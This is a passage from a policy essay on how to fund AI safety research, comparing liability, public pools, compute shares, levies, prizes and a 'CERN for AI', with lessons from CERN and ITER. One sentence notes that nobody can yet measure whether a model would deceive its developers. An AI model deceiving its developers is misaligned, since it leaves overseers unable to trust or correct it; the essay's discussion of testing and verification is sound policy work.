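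Liability makes the developer or its insurer pay after harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues want developers to be legally responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, and for safety claims that prove false. Insurance could turn this into a reason to pay for research now. If a safety method halves a 1 per cent annual chance of causing $1 billion of damage, it saves an insurer $5 million a year on average, and the insurer can offer the developer a lower premium for using it. To set the premium, though, the insurer needs evidence about how often models fail, and much of that evidence has to come from safety research. Liability is good at getting companies to adopt existing methods, which is where public funding is weakest, but it works poorly for disasters too large for anyone to insure.

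### Paying for public expertise

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published 23 recommendations in 2026 on preparing for AI systems that automate AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, explain that the measures should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear. Several would pay for research or for government expertise:

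| Recommendation | Who would pay | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| A larger CAISI | Congress | Testing, expert staff and research contracts, for at least $84 million a year |
| A consortium for AI verification | Government, industry and philanthropists | Grants, shared test hardware and a trial data centre |
| Verification prizes | Philanthropists, perhaps with federal agencies | Solutions to precise technical problems |
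| Programmes at DARPA and the NSF | Congress | Prototypes and the underlying science |
| Stronger defences against cyber and biological attacks | Mostly Congress | Measures such as an $80 million-a-year warning system for new pathogens |

With $84 million, CAISI would have about the same budget as AISI. Among other things, it could sign contracts with frontier developers that include compute subsidies for their alignment teams. Public money would then support alignment work at the companies with the most capable models, but a developer could respond by giving the same team fewer of its own chips. A contract should at least set a minimum contribution that the company has to keep making to the team.

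Verification here means checking how someone else uses their chips, for example from a data centre's power consumption or by re-running a small sample of its jobs. The Institute for Progress reports that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it. They need machines they can take apart, and one rack of the latest chips can cost more than $3 million. The proposed consortium would share this equipment. It would also run a contest in which teams make mock agreements on how they will use small clusters, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated.

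This consortium is also a pool, but its purpose is much narrower than safety research in general. That purpose suits joint funding well because the contest gives a clear test of success, hardly any company has a commercial reason to pay for the work, and the result would help governments enforce several of the other instruments, including a required share of compute.

### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

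CERN is the European laboratory near Geneva where many countries share the cost of particle accelerators too expensive for any one of them. People use "CERN for AI" to describe several different plans. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed would study models supplied by the companies, while the other projects would build advanced models themselves.

In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint for a laboratory run by European countries and their partners. It estimated that the laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposed in 2024 that many countries and companies pool their resources in a single civilian programme to develop AI safely and for everyone's benefit. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*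 (2025), Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, take in more investment as the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining projects and finally make agreements with adversaries.

These plans correct a failure that a national pool cannot. A single government tends to ignore benefits to people abroad, but an international budget could account for them. A laboratory that replaced competing developers would also end the race between them, which no grant programme can do.

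The cost depends on whether the laboratory builds frontier models. CFG's blueprint works out at €10 billion to €12 billion a year, which is less than 2 per cent of what the four largest American investors planned to spend in 2026. A laboratory of that size might train models behind the frontier but would struggle to catch up. CFG's own *Advanced AI technical state of play* urges Europe to stop trying to train competitive models from scratch on its public supercomputers and to concentrate them on work such as compute-intensive safety research. That plan is much cheaper and uses machines Europe already has.

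A single successful laboratory would hold enormous power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority to stop the project from training a new model, protected ways for staff to report dangers, and emergency pauses that either managers or engineers could start. Under this proposal, the US Congress would give the board its authority. For an international laboratory, a treaty would have to grant the same powers, and member governments would have to agree in advance that experts could overrule them.

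### The records of CERN and ITER

Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954, and it has outlasted many changes of government. Each member has one vote in the governing council and contributes according to its national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. Setting contributions by formula avoids much of the bargaining over shares that can stop companies from building a joint cluster.

CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, was still late and over budget. A 2001 review found that it would cost hundreds of millions of Swiss francs more than expected. CERN had planned to start it in 2005, but it first ran in September 2008, broke down nine days later and did not restart until November 2009. The particles it studies do not change in four years, but chips that spent four years waiting for a building would lose most of their value.

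ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, has had far worse delays. Under an agreement signed in 2006, the European Union pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9 per cent each. The partners first hoped to start the reactor in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034 and added about €5 billion to a bill that had already passed €20 billion.

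Much of the difference comes from how the members contribute. CERN's members mostly give cash, and its managers buy what they need. ITER's members make most of the parts themselves, because each wants the work for its own industry. Those parts have to fit together in France, so one late or faulty component can hold up everyone else. ITER might have been late under any budget rules, because fusion is also an unsolved problem. An AI laboratory would still do well to collect cash, because if members sent chips from their own suppliers, its engineers could spend years making incompatible machines work together.

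CERN also has advantages that a laboratory for frontier AI would lack. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results, which governments can easily accept for particle physics. They would not readily publish the parameters of a model that could help someone attack a power station. CERN has done well even though the United States has never been a member, but an AI laboratory without the United States would be cut off from most of the world's leading developers. The comparison with CERN fits Ho and colleagues' research project, whose results members could mostly publish, much better than it fits a shared frontier model.

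### Is enforcement the real shortage?

Some critics regard the idea as a distraction. They argue that the world lacks enforced rules, and that another research centre without power over companies would not change those companies' incentives. They think merging all the developers and pausing their work would improve safety, but that nobody is about to agree to this, and that the version politicians might fund is a European laboratory trying to catch up. They would prefer a treaty banning the most dangerous activities, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks how countries use nuclear material. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) supports part of the complaint, noting that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

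Some theoretical work supports putting rules first. Gan (2026) calculates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a 25 per cent safety share for each of three racing developers would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent, while a common limit on their capability research would lower it to 4.1 per cent.

But the limit works in that model only because safety researchers keep learning during the extra time, so the model supports combining enforcement with research rather than relying on rules alone.

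Supporters of joint research can also reply that inspectors need tools they don't yet have. The IAEA can measure uranium, but nobody can yet measure whether a model would deceive its developers. Bengio and colleagues point out that current tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out. The Institute for Progress expects that governments enforcing an international agreement today would have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Better technology would let them ban one kind of work and allow the rest, which would make an agreement easier to sign.

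Some plans include enforcement from the start. Belfield combines the joint laboratory with an international agency that would monitor national rules, and with an agreement not to export advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency had not certified. Countries would then have a reason to accept inspection. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the plan much harder to carry out because governments would have to agree on several new institutions.

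The critics are most persuasive when they argue against a new laboratory for training frontier models, because it would take years to build and could add another competitor to the race. Their argument is much weaker against research on verification and testing, because that research costs far less and the inspectorate they propose would need it.

### Which instruments work together

Each instrument corrects a different failure, so the choice depends on which one matters most.

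| Instrument | Who pays | Who chooses the research | Problem it solves best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National pool | Taxpayers, with donors | A public body | Research that benefits outsiders | Poor choices and changes of government |
| Required compute share | Developers | Developers, checked by auditors | Free-riding, and access to frontier models | Relabelled or pointless work |
| Levy | Developers and their customers | A public body | Free-riding, and unstable budgets | More money than researchers can use |
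| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors' staff | Official neglect and slow decisions | Dependence on a few people |
| Prizes and advance purchases | Governments or donors | Competing teams | Clear targets with no obvious best method | Good scores without real safety |
| Tax credits | Taxpayers | Companies | Research that companies nearly find worthwhile | Payment for existing work |
| Liability | Developers and insurers | Companies | Harm to outsiders, and slow adoption | Losses too large for anyone to pay |
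| International laboratory | Member states | A joint council | Neglect of people abroad, and races between countries | Delay and concentrated power |

A levy and a national pool combine most naturally, since the levy raises money and the pool spends it. The government could let developers pay part of the levy in chip-hours. A company that owed $100 million might pay $60 million in cash and supply $40 million of computing. The cash would fund the pool's salaries, and the computing would give it access to frontier-scale machines. The government would value the computing at market rental prices and count only the hours that outside researchers used, so the company could not inflate its contribution.

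A compute share works better alongside the verification consortium. Regulators could start the share at 5 per cent and use the first audits to find out how companies cheat, while the consortium develops better meters. Liability combines well with any programme that publishes its results, because it gives companies a reason to adopt methods that someone else has paid for. Philanthropists should keep separate budgets even if a large public pool exists, so that researchers rejected by the pool can apply elsewhere.

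Other combinations waste money. A tax credit for research that the law already requires would mostly reimburse companies for obeying it. Charging developers a levy on top of a large compute share could lead them to cut the safety research they still do voluntarily. An international laboratory could coexist with national programmes, but a government that waits for one could lose a decade. National pools could share their tests and results now, and later jointly fund an experiment that none could afford alone.
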